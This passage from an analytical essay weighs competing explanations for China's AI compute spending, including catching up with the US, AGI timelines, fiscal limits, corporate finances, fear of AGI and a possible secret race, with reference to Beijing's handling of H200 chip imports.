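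A follower needs enough compute to reproduce the leader's last advance, and should buy more when the leader's advantage grows or the leader stops sharing what it learns. This explanation ties Chinese spending to American progress more closely than any other. The August deliveries are consistent with it, since they were meant to help Chinese laboratories keep up. Their size is also consistent, as Tom's Hardware compares 10,000 H200s to the clusters used to train models of GPT-4's generation, while American laboratories now use more than 100,000 chips at once.

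Leaders who expected AGI to take longer would spend differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers consider today's methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Chan adds that Chinese technology leaders rarely predict sudden change. The boldest warning he cites, from a DeepSeek researcher, is that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years.

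Leaders with such views would probably invest first in things that take a decade to pay off, such as chip factories and power stations, and then build many more data centres once Chinese chips are good enough. They would probably build these data centres even if American progress had slowed by then, whereas leaders who were only following the United States would lose interest. China's behaviour so far is consistent with both explanations.

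Lack of money is another possibility. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026), on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, cites a "general drying up of government revenue" as a reason to expect less from China's promises to train people abroad in AI. In January 2026 Xi warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says epoch-making technological transformation of AI can change the human*.

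Fiscal strain may explain why the state builds few large data centres itself, but it does not explain why Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that companies wanted to buy. A government that was merely short of money should welcome any computing power that someone else would pay for.

Companies build most of China's data centres, so their finances may explain the spending better than their leaders' opinions do. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* puts the combined value of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi in January 2026 at $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla's and 27% of Nvidia's. It attributes these low valuations partly to industrial policy, because subsidies draw many companies into the same field, where competition cuts their profits. Investors also can't tell how long the support will last, so they charge more for capital.

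If this explanation is right, China's AI spending should follow profits, loans and share prices more closely than Party statements. The rise in 2026 fits this prediction well. Tencent's capital expenditure nearly tripled in a year, although officials published nothing announcing a new belief in AGI. Total spending is therefore better evidence of what Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance expect to earn than of Xi's view of scaling.

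China's leaders might also believe in AGI and be afraid of it. Victor Shih, who studies China's elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, discussed the Party's fear that AGI could undermine its authority in an interview summarised in Metacast's *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025). Leaders with this fear might hold back *because* they thought scaling worked, and they would probably keep the strongest models under close control. Beijing did make Baidu wait months in 2023 before releasing its chatbot to the public. But in July 2026 Xi again encouraged open-source AI, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Fear of AGI therefore doesn't seem to drive policy now, though Sheehan thinks the end of the speech left room to change course.

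The remaining possibility is that China is racing in secret. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

Chan gives reasons to doubt it, including that state institutes openly put general AI in their names and that Beijing lets company founders talk about AGI in public. He also proposes three signs of a race, none of which he saw when he wrote in February 2026: a rush to import H200 chips, a state takeover of the large companies' data centres, and a move from open to closed models.

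The third sign, open release, is the weakest. Even a laboratory racing towards AGI might release its models openly until it took the lead, because this helps a company with a small marketing budget win users around the world. The first two signs are more informative because they concern compute, which any attempt to reach AGI through scaling would need in huge amounts.

Beijing's handling of the H200s is particularly hard to reconcile with a secret race. It could have let ByteDance or Alibaba import the chips for ordinary business and then quietly diverted them. Some secret work with H200s is likely, since Business Day reports that buyers linked to China's military have looked for them on the grey market. But leaders running a secret programme to reach AGI through scaling would have strong reason to bring over the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.
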